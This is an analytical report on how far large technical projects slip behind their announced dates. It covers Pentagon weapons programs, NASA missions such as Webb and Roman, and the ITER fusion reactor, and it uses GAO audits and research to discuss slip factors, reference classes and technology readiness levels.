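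The size of the slip relative to the plan is harder to establish without the planned durations, but a rough estimate can use 132 months, the average duration of programs that have reached IOC. If a program of that length finished 14 months late, its plan was 118 months and its slip factor is 1.12. A delay of 2.5 years gives 1.29, and a delay of five years gives 1.83. The delays in the table above therefore probably correspond to slip factors between about 1.1 and 1.8. GAO reported these cases partly because they were late, so the midpoint of that range is not a median for all weapons programs.

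The F-35 fighter is near the top of that range. The Pentagon completed the last phase of the original development program in March 2024, more than a decade later than planned, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). Development began in October 2001, so it took about 22.4 years against a plan of at most 12.4, a slip factor of at least 1.8.

The slip factor can rise even when programs get faster. In a 2018 study, the Department of Defense found that the median time from program start to IOC had fallen from 7.6 to 6.8 years compared with data reported in 2016, but schedule growth had increased because recent plans were more aggressive. If the planned time had fallen from a hypothetical six years to five, the slip factor would have risen from 1.27 to 1.36, even though the weapons arrived almost ten months sooner.

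An ambitious planner's announced date may need a larger correction than a cautious planner's, yet the ambitious planner may still finish first. A slip factor taken from programs with cautious schedules will be too small for a program with an aggressive one.

The Pentagon's sample included both active programs and those that had just reached IOC, so the result depends partly on which programs were in the sample. In an earlier study, the Department of Defense found that median schedule growth fell between 2015 and 2016, mainly because some very late programs reached IOC or were restructured, while new programs with little time to slip joined the sample. The overall distributions for 2015, 2016 and 2017 did not differ significantly. There is little sign of improvement over a longer period either, as the typical major program has slipped in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

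CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that programs which begin with realistic schedules slip less. This is nearly true by definition unless someone judges the schedule realistic before knowing the outcome. Its finding about oversight is more informative: programs begun under strong central oversight had shorter cycle times and less schedule growth. CSIS suggests that such oversight checks the armed services' tendency to "sell" programs with optimistic schedules. The result is a correlation, and periods of strong oversight may have differed in other ways. But the explanation fits GAO's findings that the Pentagon must secure long-term funding before it fully understands a program, and that it has reason to award large contracts quickly so that the money does not go elsewhere.

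Canceled programs are missing from these records too. In April 2026 the Space Force ended OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion in spending. By then OCX had taken longer than the average program that reached initial operational capability (IOC). The Army canceled its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years. The Navy cut its planned fleet of Constellation class frigates from 20 ships to two, and both remain under review. GAO attributes all three decisions to development problems that had greatly extended the schedules.

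### The five-year pathway

The Pentagon uses the middle tier of acquisition to try to avoid such long programs. Its two routes, rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, are each meant to finish within five years. The Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion in the 23 programs that GAO reviewed.

The five-year limit applies to one stage of work, so a weapon can take much longer. Carson reports that 15 fast-track programs in the 2025 assessment planned to reach initial operational capability (IOC), but six of them expected several more years of development after the fast-track stage. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines began on the fast-track pathway and later moved to the ordinary one. The Air Force now expects it to reach IOC 14 years after its fast-track start. GAO found that the IOC date had slipped by more than 15 months since 2023.

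The five years can also start after a program enters the pathway. The Army put its XM30 infantry combat vehicle on the pathway in 2018, but its five years count from 2021, when the program first committed funds. Five years from 2018 would have ended in 2023. In early 2026 the contractors had not yet delivered the prototypes.

Some fast-track dates were requirements rather than forecasts. The Air Force wanted the first sets of new sensors for its F-22 fighter by fiscal year 2028, but officials told GAO that the service had recognized from the start that 2029 was the earliest date it could support. They now expect to finish in June 2029, which would be late against the requirement but about on time by the planners' own estimate.

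An early finish can also be misleading. The Navy ended the fast-track stage of an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile program ahead of schedule without delivering a usable weapon. A database that recorded only planned and actual end dates would show a slip factor below 1.

Where the aim stayed the same, some delays have been modest. Conventional Prompt Strike, a Navy hypersonic missile, had until October 2024 to complete its prototyping stage. It passed the main test in April 2025, about six months late, for a slip factor of 1.1 against the five-year limit. The Space Force launched the first 42 satellites of a new communications network a year later than planned. The schedule for the Air Force's fast-track hypersonic cruise missile program is less secure. The Air Force has cut the planned flight tests from seven to five, and officials told GAO that the schedule has effectively no margin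 left.

Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's defense acquisition work, told Defense News that programs increasingly use the pathway to mature technologies, although it is meant for prototyping or fielding a weapon. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," she said. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs entered the pathway with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. Only one of the four programs that took the rapid fielding route since 2018 has fully moved into production.

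The pathway has had successes. The Army has deployed two batteries of its Mid-Range Capability missile system, which sank a cargo vessel in an exercise with Australia in July 2025. The F-15EX fighter went from rapid fielding to full-rate production within five years, but its critical technologies were already mature when it entered the pathway.

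## Slippage records for NASA missions and the ITER fusion reactor

Like the Pentagon, NASA often promises a date for something nobody has built before, and GAO audits those promises every year. NASA makes its promises at a later stage, after the project team has worked out the concept, developed the technology and completed a preliminary design. At a review called key decision point C, senior officials then decide whether to go ahead, and they set the baseline.

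The baseline date is usually a launch date, and it includes spare time. The project manager controls some of that time and NASA headquarters controls the rest. A project that misses its baseline has already used up this spare time, so its official delay understates how far it has fallen behind its working schedule.

### The 2026 table of delays

The latest audit, GAO's *NASA* (2026), covers 36 projects that each cost more than $250 million. NASA had set a baseline and started development for 18 of them, and the delays of these 18 totaled 14 years.

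| Project | Delay in years | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar electric propulsion, a set of thrusters | 4.1 | In testing |
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, a quiet supersonic aircraft | 3.8 | First flew in October 2025 |
| Orion, a capsule for astronauts | 3.0 | Launched in April 2026 |
| NISAR, a radar satellite built with India | 2.8 | Launched in July 2025 |
| Roman, a space telescope | 0.6 | Awaiting launch |
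| IMAP, a space science probe | −0.3 | Launched in September 2025 |
| Two canceled projects | 0 | Will not finish |
| Two paused projects | 0 | Under review |
| A lunar lander | 0 | Under review |
| Seven other projects | 0 | Unfinished |

The table gives delays in years but not the planned durations needed to calculate slip factors. Roman's original plan allowed 80 months from baseline to launch. If the four latest projects had plans of the same length, their slip factors would be between 1.4 and 1.6.

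Only two of the 18 projects in the table slipped in the past year, by a month each, and the average delay across all 18 is about nine months. Most of the projects haven't finished, so these figures may understate their final delays. The five that had flown by the end of August 2026 were an average of 22 months late. IMAP was three months early and Roman about two, while NISAR was 34 months late, Orion 36 and the supersonic aircraft 45.

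That is probably too high for a typical NASA project, because late projects are overrepresented here, as they are among the Pentagon's unfinished programs. GAO's averages from earlier years fall between the two figures. According to GAO's *NASA* (2020), the average launch delay was 12 months in 2020 and 13 months in 2019.

The total of 14 years is even less useful for judging whether NASA is improving. It rose by 11 months between the 2025 and 2026 audits, although the projects in development moved a month earlier overall, because two projects that had finished a combined 12 months early left the table. Next year the five projects that have flown will also leave. If nothing else slips, the total will fall to about four years, all of it from the thrusters, even if no unfinished project makes up any time.

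### Canceled and paused projects with no delay

Twelve of the 18 projects have a delay of zero, and five of those are canceled, paused or under review.

NASA canceled a project to fly aircraft with hybrid electric engines about two years before the planned first flight, after spending 30% of the development money. GAO's table still lists the project's current date as May 2028, the same as its baseline. NASA also canceled Block 1B, an upgrade to its moon rocket, in May 2026. Block 1B had been running late but had covered the delay with its schedule reserve, and had one month of reserve left.

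Gateway, a small space station planned for lunar orbit, also has a recorded delay of zero, although it was likely to miss its launch date by more than six months before NASA paused the program in March 2026. SpaceX was more than a year behind on several major steps toward the lunar lander, including a test of transferring fuel between spacecraft in orbit, but the lander's baseline date of February 2028 had not changed.

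A baseline set late can hide a long delay, as it did for the paused launch tower for the upgraded rocket. When NASA awarded the contract in June 2019, the contractor was supposed to complete the final evaluations by February 2023, 44 months later. When work stopped in February 2026, NASA expected delivery between March and July 2027, which would have been 93 to 97 months after the award, a slip factor of 2.1 to 2.2. But NASA had set the tower's formal baseline years after the contract, with a date of September 2027, so the tower was officially ahead of schedule.

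The other seven projects at zero are going ahead, but they have had little chance to be late. Two had only just received their baselines. Three were not due until September 2026 for their system integration review, which comes just before the whole spacecraft is assembled. The remaining two had started assembly and testing within the past year, and a review discussed below found that most slippage comes after this point. One of the seven, a solar observatory called MUSE, had already postponed its integration review from April to September 2026 while keeping its launch date of November 2027.

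The table omits some of the longest delays. NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station under a program that has no formal baseline, so GAO leaves it out of the total. SpaceX's system was due in April 2017 and received NASA's approval in November 2020, 43 months late. Boeing's was due in August 2017, and GAO lists its current date as fall 2026. Including Boeing's nine-year delay would raise the total from 14 years to about 23.

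Mars Sample Return, NASA's plan to bring back Martian rocks, is also missing. NASA began closing down the program before setting a baseline for it, so it can never count as late.

Cancellation after the baseline has been fairly rare. Of the 52 major projects that appeared in GAO's annual reports from 2009 to 2026 and have since left development, NASA canceled three, and two more launched but did not reach orbit. Leaving out canceled projects therefore distorts NASA's long-run record much less than it distorts the 2026 table, which GAO compiled just after NASA had rewritten its lunar plans. The cancellation rate is low partly because some weak projects end before key decision point C.

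### What new baselines did to the record

NASA has rebaselined four of the five late projects. GAO's main table measures delays from the original dates. The revised dates, which differ greatly from the originals, are in a separate table.

| Project | New baseline adopted | Months late against original date | Months late against new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar electric propulsion | March 2022 | 49 | 3 |
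| Supersonic aircraft | January 2024 | 45 | 12 |
| Orion | August 2021 | 36 | 23 |
| NISAR | August 2022 | 34 | 9 |

Measuring from the revised dates instead of the original ones reduces the combined delay from 13.7 years to 3.9. NASA made some of these revisions when the original date could no longer be met. It adopted NISAR's new date one month before the satellite was originally due to launch, and the aircraft's new date two years after the original one had passed.

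The revised dates slipped too. In January 2024 NASA expected the aircraft to fly in nine months, but it took 21, a slip factor of 2.3. Orion's new plan allowed 33 months, but the mission took 56, a factor of 1.7. NISAR's allowed 26, and the mission took 35, a factor of 1.3. Part of NISAR's last delay came from outside the project, because India's space agency had to investigate a failed launch on another mission before it could clear the rocket. Three projects are too few to set a correction, but they give no reason to trust a revised date more than an original one.

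The thrusters have stayed closest to their new date, partly because the work has changed. Engineers planned to run one for 23,000 hours to prove that it would last, which takes about three and three-quarter years if the thruster fires roughly 70% of the time. The test could not start before August 2026, so the full run would have ended around May 2030, after the current date of January 2029. In June 2026 officials said they expected to meet the January 2029 date because NASA had assigned the thrusters to a different mission, which needs fewer hours.

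### Roman and Webb

The Roman telescope launched early, but GAO's table counts it as seven months late because the table uses NASA's committed launch date. NASA's original baseline, set in February 2020, called for a launch by October 2026. In June 2021 NASA moved the commitment to May 2027 because of the pandemic, but the team later worked toward August 2026. Roman launched on August 30, 2026, according to *NASA’s Dark Universe-Seeking Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Launches* (2026), a notice from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built one of its instruments.

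Roman launched 78 months after its baseline. Its slip factor is just under 1.0 against the original plan of 80 months, and 0.9 against the revised commitment of 87 months, which was May 2027. A forecaster who treated that date as an ordinary estimate and added 20% would have predicted a launch in October 2028, more than two years too late. Accounting for Roman's early launch lowers the 14-year total to about 13.3 years.

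The James Webb Space Telescope had a much worse record. Russell (2021), testifying to Congress on behalf of GAO in *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes*, said that before NASA approved Webb's development, its expected launch dates ranged from 2007 to 2011. Webb launched in December 2021, 90 months after its first baseline launch date.

| Date set in | Promised launch | Months promised | Months taken | Slip factor |
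|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 (baseline) | June 2014 | 58 | 148 | 2.6 |
| September 2011 | October 2018 | 85 | 123 | 1.4 |
| September 2017 | June 2019 | 21 | 51 | 2.4 |
| March 2018 | May 2020 | 26 | 45 | 1.7 |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | 33 | 42 | 1.3 |
| July 2020 | October 2021 | 15 | 17 | 1.1 |

Measuring the telescope's delay from 1999 instead of 2009 changes the slip factor little. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) puts the October 2018 launch date more than a decade after the one NASA projected in 1999. If that first projection was 2007, the telescope took 22 years from 1999 instead of 8, a slip factor of about 2.8. The 2009 baseline was hardly more realistic than the 1999 projection, despite ten more years of preparation.

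The 2011 plan did better, perhaps because it allowed much more time and included 13 months of reserve. But the team used up that reserve, and the date NASA announced in September 2017 was almost as inaccurate as the first, even though Webb was then supposedly only 21 months from launch. As engineers joined the major parts of the spacecraft, they kept finding technical faults and workmanship errors.

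NASA staff sometimes knew that the official date was unlikely. GAO's January 2020 report, also titled *James Webb Space Telescope*, found that the project was working toward a March 2021 launch but that its staff estimated only a 12% chance of meeting that date. Anyone who took March 2021 as a median forecast would have been badly misled, although nobody had concealed the odds.

### Schedule growth across completed missions

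Roman and Webb are both famous, so their schedules are weak evidence about the ordinary mission. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) compared earlier studies of whole groups of missions. Three of those studies gave average schedule growth as a percentage, which is the same measure as schedule overrun.

| Missions in study | Average schedule growth | Average cost growth |
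|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22% | 27% |
| 25 | 56% | 68% |
| 10 | 36% | 76% |

The studies differ in which missions they cover and in the point from which they measure slippage. Eight of the ten missions in the smallest study also appear in the study of 40, so the smallest study adds little independent evidence. The studies of 40 and 25 missions have no missions in common, and their combined average slippage is about 35%.

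The study of 40 missions is the better record for a forecaster, because all of its missions had launched. In the study of 25, six had not yet launched in 2010 and NASA had canceled two others. Webb was one of the six and was planned for launch in 2014, so the final average for that group was probably higher than 56%.

The Council's charts of the same data describe the 22% growth as in excess of reserves, so the overrun against a working schedule without reserves would be larger. The study's starting point also makes some missions look less delayed. Gravity Probe B, a satellite that tested Einstein's theory of gravity, was in development for 40 years before its launch in 2004, but the study counted from fiscal year 1994, when NASA had already spent $128 million on it.

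Missions with large schedule growth also tended to have large cost growth. Across the 40 missions, schedule growth accounted statistically for 64% of the variation in cost growth. The correlation would have been even stronger without the missions that had to launch when the planets were in the right position. A launch window to Mars opens about every 26 months, so a late team will spend heavily to avoid missing it. The Mars Exploration Rovers and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, for example, went well over budget but had little or no schedule growth.

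A fixed launch window therefore makes small delays less common, but missing one can be expensive and can delay other projects. Psyche, a mission to an asteroid, slipped by a year, partly because it lacked staff in critical positions. According to GAO, its problems delayed a Venus mission by at least three years. Most announced technologies have no such window, so the Mars missions' record of launching on time is a poor guide to them.

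The Council also found that schedules slip most after engineers start assembling and testing the complete spacecraft. Problems often begin earlier but show up only when the parts have to work together, so a project that reports no delay during design may still finish late.

### ITER's announced dates

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shared by Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Its magnets are meant to hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas in which atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The partners want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen.

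The partners signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, and construction began in 2010, according to a chronology from the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics (IPP). Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that until 2011, first plasma was planned for 2016. The later dates in this table come from that history and from ITER's announcements.

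| Date set in | First operation | Full magnetic energy | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years to first operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 (agreement) | 2016 | – | – | 10 |
| 2011 | 2019 | – | – | 8 |
| 2012 | 2020 | – | – | 8 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 | 10 |

Every announcement since 2006 has put ITER's first operation eight to ten years away. Taken literally, the last two rows mean that the project was further from operating in 2024 than in 2016.

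ITER's *First plasma* (2016) describes how hundreds of engineers, technicians and schedulers arrived at the 2025 date by spending nearly 18 months reconciling information from manufacturers in more than twenty countries with progress on the site. The ITER Council, which represents the partners, called the result "challenging but technically achievable", according to ITER's *It's now official* (2016). This was an unusually thorough use of the inside view, but the date was still nine years too early.

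ITER acknowledged publicly in October 2020 that it could not meet the 2025 date, but it did not present a full replacement until mid-2024. For almost four years, the official baseline still listed a date that the project had abandoned.

### ITER's slip factors

The 2024 plan changed what first operation means. Under the 2016 plan, first plasma was to be a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, less than 1% of the full current, in a machine without several of its main parts. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, called it "symbolic". Workers would then have installed the missing parts in stages. Under the new plan, they will install many of those parts before the machine starts up and then begin 27 months of research, according to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024).

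A forecaster can therefore get very different slip factors from the same project. The factors here are calculated from whole calendar years, on the assumption that ITER meets its current dates.

| Milestone | Counted from | Promised | Now expected | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2006 agreement | 2016 | 2034 | 2.8 |
| First operation | 2010 start of construction | 2016 | 2034 | 4.0 |
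| First operation | 2016 plan | 2025 | 2034 | 2.0 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2016 plan | 2033 | 2036 | 1.2 |
| Deuterium-deuterium operation | 2016 plan | 2035 | 2035 | 1.0 |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2016 plan | 2035 | 2039 | 1.2 |

ITER emphasizes the later milestones, where the delay is only three or four years. This is partly fair, because reaching full power with the proper fuel is closer to the machine's purpose than a brief test. The 2034 start is also not simply the old first plasma delayed by nine years, since the reactor will be able to do much more when it starts.

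But the low slip factors depend on work that nobody has done yet. The 2016 plan allowed ten years between first operation and the use of deuterium and tritium, and the new plan allows five. It also cuts the time between first operation and full magnetic energy from eight years to two. Some of this shortening is reasonable, because workers will have installed more of the machine before first operation. If deuterium-tritium operation still came ten years after first operation, it would start in 2044 and its slip factor would be 1.5 instead of 1.2.

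The dates from before 2016 matter even more, because the wait for ITER, counted from the agreement, is 28 years instead of ten. It will be longer if ITER also misses 2034.

### Why ITER is late

ITER gives several reasons for missing the 2016 plan. The pandemic closed factories, delayed shipping and made it harder to inspect parts. Some first-of-a-kind components were harder to make than expected. ITER also blames quality problems in design and manufacturing, as well as its own project culture. It concedes that some manufacturing and assembly plans were too optimistic.

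Two faults were especially serious. Sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the plasma, had defects where workers needed to weld them together. Corrosion had also cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield, as World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June* (2024) reported. Repairing the shield meant replacing the pipes and machining two millimeters off the panels, according to slides Becoulet presented for ITER.

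Such trouble is less surprising given the machine's scale. ITER's largest magnet system has a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes and is designed to store 41 gigajoules of energy. The previous record holder, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, has a cold mass of 370 tonnes and stores about one gigajoule. Planners could not use experience with the smaller magnet to predict how long everything would take at this size.

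The pandemic can explain only part of the 18-year delay, because first plasma had already slipped nine years, from 2016 to 2025, before Covid-19. In 2014 an independent review said the project was in "a malaise" and recommended an overhaul of its management. ITER's list of causes covers the missed 2025 date, but a forecaster also has to explain why the project missed the three dates before it.

Work has since gone much better against the new plan. Becoulet reports a schedule performance index of 0.99 for 2024, meaning the project completed 99% of the work it had scheduled. Assembly has restarted and is close to plan, which is encouraging, but the index measures progress against a schedule drawn up after the delays. ITER had a similar record when it adopted the previous plan. According to an ITER press release (2016), its Council noted that the project had met every milestone to date on or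 ahead of schedule, and took this as a good sign for launching operations in December 2025. Four years later, ITER had given up on that date.

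## Choosing past projects that resemble the one being forecast

A forecaster correcting ITER's dates could use the record of 191 nuclear power plants, but none was a fusion reactor. Large fusion machines would be a closer match, but there are only a few of them. Most choices of a reference class involve this trade-off between the number of cases and their similarity to the project being forecast.

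### Broad and narrow classes

A small class gives unreliable percentiles. Suppose a forecaster finds ten similar projects and takes the eighth-lowest slip factor as the P80. If the ten are a random sample, there is a 90% chance that this value lies between the 49th and 91st percentiles of all such projects. An allowance meant to cover 80% of projects may therefore cover only about half of them. With 100 projects, the range narrows to between the 72nd and 85th percentiles.

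Each new condition shrinks the class. If a forecaster starts with 1,000 projects and applies five conditions, and half of the remaining projects meet each one, about 31 are left. If only a quarter meet each one, about one is left.

A broad class can be the better choice even when its members differ from the project being forecast. Suppose schedule overruns have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The mean of eight close cases then has a standard error of 40 ÷ √8, or about 14 points. A much larger class will usually give a better estimate if its true mean is within 14 points of the true mean for the close cases, and a worse one if the gap is wider.

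### Testing whether to pool two groups

Nobody knows the true gap between two groups' average overruns, so researchers often use a significance test to decide whether to pool the groups. They assume that the true averages are the same and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. If this probability, called the p-value, is below 5%, they keep the groups separate. Otherwise, they often pool them.

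Failing to find a difference in a small sample doesn't show that the groups are alike. The transport study included eight British railways. If overruns have a standard deviation of 40 points, a test comparing those eight with 125 foreign railways would miss a true difference of 20 points about seven times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 42 British railways.

A confidence interval is more informative. On the same assumptions, if British railways were observed to do 20 points better than foreign ones, the 95% interval would run from 49 points better to 9 points worse. A forecaster who sees that range is unlikely to conclude that the two groups are the same. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With several thousand projects in each group, even a two-point difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

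*An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) describes a similar test on new technologies. El-Khoury, Kenley and a colleague had compared how long technologies at NASA and the Department of Energy took to move from one stage of development to the next. They found no significant difference and took this as support for applying the results across agencies. However, the NASA record covers only 19 technologies, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison used little data and only a few of the stages.

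### The technology readiness scale

Those stages come from the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale that NASA introduced in the 1980s to compare the maturity of different technologies.

| Level | What engineers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles |
| 2 | Worked out a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works |
| 4 | Tested components in a laboratory |
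| 5 | Tested components in realistic conditions |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype in realistic conditions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in space |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight |
| 9 | Used the system successfully on a mission |

A level applies to a particular use. A sensor that works every day on airliners could be at level 9 for that use but only at level 4 for a Venus probe, because nobody has tested it in Venus's heat.

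Projects don't always go through every readiness level. The National Academies give the Mars Pathfinder rover as an example of level 7, flying a prototype, but note that engineers normally do this only when a technology is relatively risky and critical to the mission. A technology can therefore go straight from a ground test to a finished spacecraft.

### Schedule overruns by starting level

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the starting maturity of 28 NASA programs with their schedule overruns. They measured each program's maturity by averaging the technology readiness levels of its components, weighted by cost, and rounding down, so 4.62 counted as level 4.

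| Starting level | Mean schedule overrun | Overrun from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

The curve in the last column has the formula

overrun = 8.29 × exp(−0.56 × TRL)

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets, and an overrun of 0.88 means 88%. Since exp(−0.56) is about 0.57, each additional level of maturity cuts the expected overrun by 43%. Starting one level lower multiplies it by 1.75.

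Overruns vary widely around these averages, especially among immature programs. At every level, at least one program finished almost exactly on schedule. Dubos and colleagues also fitted a curve to the worst overrun at each level, which gives about 209% at level 4, 67% at level 6 and 21% at level 8. Starting maturity therefore seems to be a better guide to a program's worst-case overrun than to its actual overrun. A three-year program that starts at level 4 could take anything from three years to more than nine.

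Each level had only about six programs, too few to show the shape of the distribution of overruns. To recommend schedule margins, Dubos and colleagues assumed a bell curve, which gave a P80 overrun of 43% at level 6. If overruns at that level have a fat tail, as they do in IT, a bell curve would understate the chance of a very long delay.

Averaging the maturity of a spacecraft's components can also make the forecast overrun too low. Suppose half of the budget goes to parts at level 8 and half to parts at level 4. The average is level 6, for which the curve gives an overrun of 29%. But the spacecraft can't launch until its least mature essential part is ready, and for level 4 the curve gives 88%. Dubos and Saleh later modeled a spacecraft as a portfolio, taking into account the number of instruments and the maturity of each.

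### Extending the curve to early research

None of the 28 programs started below level 4. If the same curve held at lower levels, the mean overrun would be about 155% at level 3, 270% at level 2 and 470% at level 1. A project promised in three years would then take about 7.6, 11 and 17 years, respectively. No data support these figures, and they depend heavily on the choice of curve.

Technology readiness levels are ranks, so they could be labeled A to I instead of 1 to 9 without losing information. A formula that multiplies the level by a constant assumes that all steps are the same size. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, concluded that the steps are unequal and can differ between technologies.

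Edmund Conrow, who has written on risk management, tried to space the levels more realistically. He asked experts to compare the maturity of all 36 pairs of levels, and fitted this formula to their answers:

adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

On this scale, the distance from level 1 to level 4 is half the distance from level 6 to level 7. El-Khoury and Kenley object that "maturity" is too vague for experts to say how many times more mature one level is than another. But the adjusted scale is still useful for checking how much the extrapolation depends on the spacing between levels.

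The next table extends three lines fitted to the same five averages. The last two columns are new calculations, using a straight line and an exponential curve on Conrow's scale.

| Starting level | Published curve | Straight line | Curve on Conrow's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 155% | 90% | 83% |
| 2 | 270% | 108% | 92% |
| 1 | 470% | 126% | 95% |

Each of the three fits accounts for at least 90% of the variation in the five averages, yet their predicted overruns at level 1 range from 95% to 470%. The straight line is flawed because it gives a negative overrun at level 9, but that doesn't make the published curve right at level 1. A forecaster can reasonably expect larger overruns below level 4 but can't tell from these data how much larger. Project records also may not apply to such early research at all.

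### The dispute over the NASA curve

In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, Conrow (2011) disputed several of Dubos and colleagues' claims about schedule risk, probability distributions and modeling, and reexamined the 28 programs. His critique appeared in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*, which had published a version of their study in 2008. They do not appear to have published a reply.

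The disagreement is partly about R², the share of variation that a fitted curve accounts for. Dubos and colleagues reported an R² of 0.94 for a curve fitted to five averages. Averaging removes the differences between programs at the same level, and those differences make a single program hard to predict.

Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, had earlier run a regression on data from Lee and Thomas, who also compiled the data on the 28 programs. According to El-Khoury and Kenley, he got an R² of 0.26, so starting maturity accounted for about a quarter of the variation in schedule change. When he repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues and adjusted for the small sample, he got values of 0.52 and 0.02. He must also have done the regression differently, because with five averages the adjustment alone would lower 0.94 only to 0.92.

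With an R² of 0.26, maturity would still be useful for choosing a class, but not precise enough to justify a separate correction for each level. With 28 programs, the finest division the data can support is probably between programs that start below level 6 and those that start at level 6 or above.

El-Khoury and Kenley's 19 NASA technologies, all from aeronautics, give some further support for a division near level 6. The standard deviation of the time still needed to reach level 9 was more than ten years at levels up to 5, but 5.6 years at level 6. Part of that drop comes from one technology, the tiltrotor, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. The record also includes only technologies that eventually reached level 6 or level 9, so it leaves out those that developers abandoned earlier.

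Fast progress in a laboratory may not predict fast progress later. In the same record, technologies that moved quickly from level 2 to level 3 usually moved quickly from level 3 to level 4 as well, with a correlation of 0.91. But speed in the early stages had no consistent relation to speed after level 6, perhaps because a technology then passes from researchers to the engineers who build the working system. This finding is tentative because only about a dozen technologies had data for those later stages.

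### Weapons begun with mature and immature technology

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assessed 62 weapon systems and found that only 16% had fully mature technologies when development started. Costs rose by 32.3% in programs that began with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. The previous year's edition found that research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in programs that began with immature technologies.

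These percentages are for cost, not schedule, and the 2.6% probably comes from only about ten programs, since 16% of 62 is about ten. Programs that begin with unproven technology may also be more ambitious in other ways, which would widen the gap even if the technology's maturity itself had little effect.

Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) found in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* that technology maturity was related to changes in schedule during full development, but not to changes in cost. This conflicts with the cost gap that GAO reported, but it is better evidence for forecasting a date. Conrow, the critic of the NASA curve, was one of the four authors, so he also found a link between maturity and delay.

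Katz and colleagues found that design maturity, the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was related to both cost growth and delay. Forecasters seldom have this figure when a company first announces a date, but it can help them update the forecast later.

Immature technology can also stay immature for years. In 2026 GAO reported that nine programs had entered the Pentagon's fast-track pathway since 2018 with several immature technologies and had made limited progress in maturing them.

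### Repetition of standard units

Most solar farms finish on time, while most nuclear plants finish late. In their book, Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of this difference to modularity, which means building something large from many copies of a standard unit. Maturity can't fully explain the difference, since engineers have built both for decades.

Builders who repeat the same task can learn early how far their schedule is off. If a crew plans to install 10,000 solar panels in 100 days and the first 1,000 take 12 days instead of 10, it has a slip factor of 1.2 and can correct its finish date with nine-tenths of the work still to do. A faulty panel also needn't delay the others. Reactor builders do many large tasks only once, so they learn less from the early work about how long the rest will take, and one serious fault can keep the whole plant from starting.

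Solar farms are simpler and quicker to build than nuclear plants, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Wind farms and the Navy's Flight III destroyers also repeat a standard design, yet on average they have run late. A forecaster should therefore check whether the builder has already produced the units at the promised rate.

### How delay spreads between tasks

Two projects with equally mature technology can also differ in how easily one late task holds up the rest. A delay passes to the next task only if it is longer than the spare time between them (Vazquez, 2026). If plumbers are due to finish on Thursday and painters are due to start the following Tuesday, the plumbers can finish two working days late without delaying the painters. If the plumbers finish four working days late, the painters start two working days late.

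Whether such delays die out depends on how many tasks wait for each task on average and what share of those waiting tasks a late task delays. Suppose two tasks wait for each one. If the share is 40%, 100 late tasks make another 80 late, those make 64 more late, and the delay fades after reaching about 400 further tasks. If the share is 60%, 100 late tasks make another 120 late, those make 144 more late, and the delay can spread through the whole project. The threshold share is one divided by the average number of waiting tasks, or 50% in this example.

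Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, tested this on 323 schedules from different stages of 77 construction projects, worth more than $10 billion in total. Each schedule had between 100 and 16,000 tasks. They counted the tasks that were late by more than their total spare time, which is enough to move the project's end date. Below the threshold, fewer than 1% of tasks were that late. Above it, the share rose gradually and reached 15% in some cases, although some projects had almost no such delays.

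Part of this pattern follows from the method. The researchers calculated the share of links that pass on delays from the actual delays in finished tasks, so a project with many long delays will tend to score high on both measures. This also means that nobody can calculate the share before work begins. But a forecaster can check how much spare time a schedule has, and a plan with hardly any is more likely to end up above the threshold.

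Project managers usually concentrate on the critical path, the chain of tasks with no spare time, where any delay moves the end date. In the 77 projects, the critical path's share of the schedule fell to about a sixth of its size when the number of tasks was ten times larger. A measure based on the path's length had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how widely delays spread. A report that the critical path is on schedule is therefore less reassuring for a project with 10,000 tasks than for one with 100.

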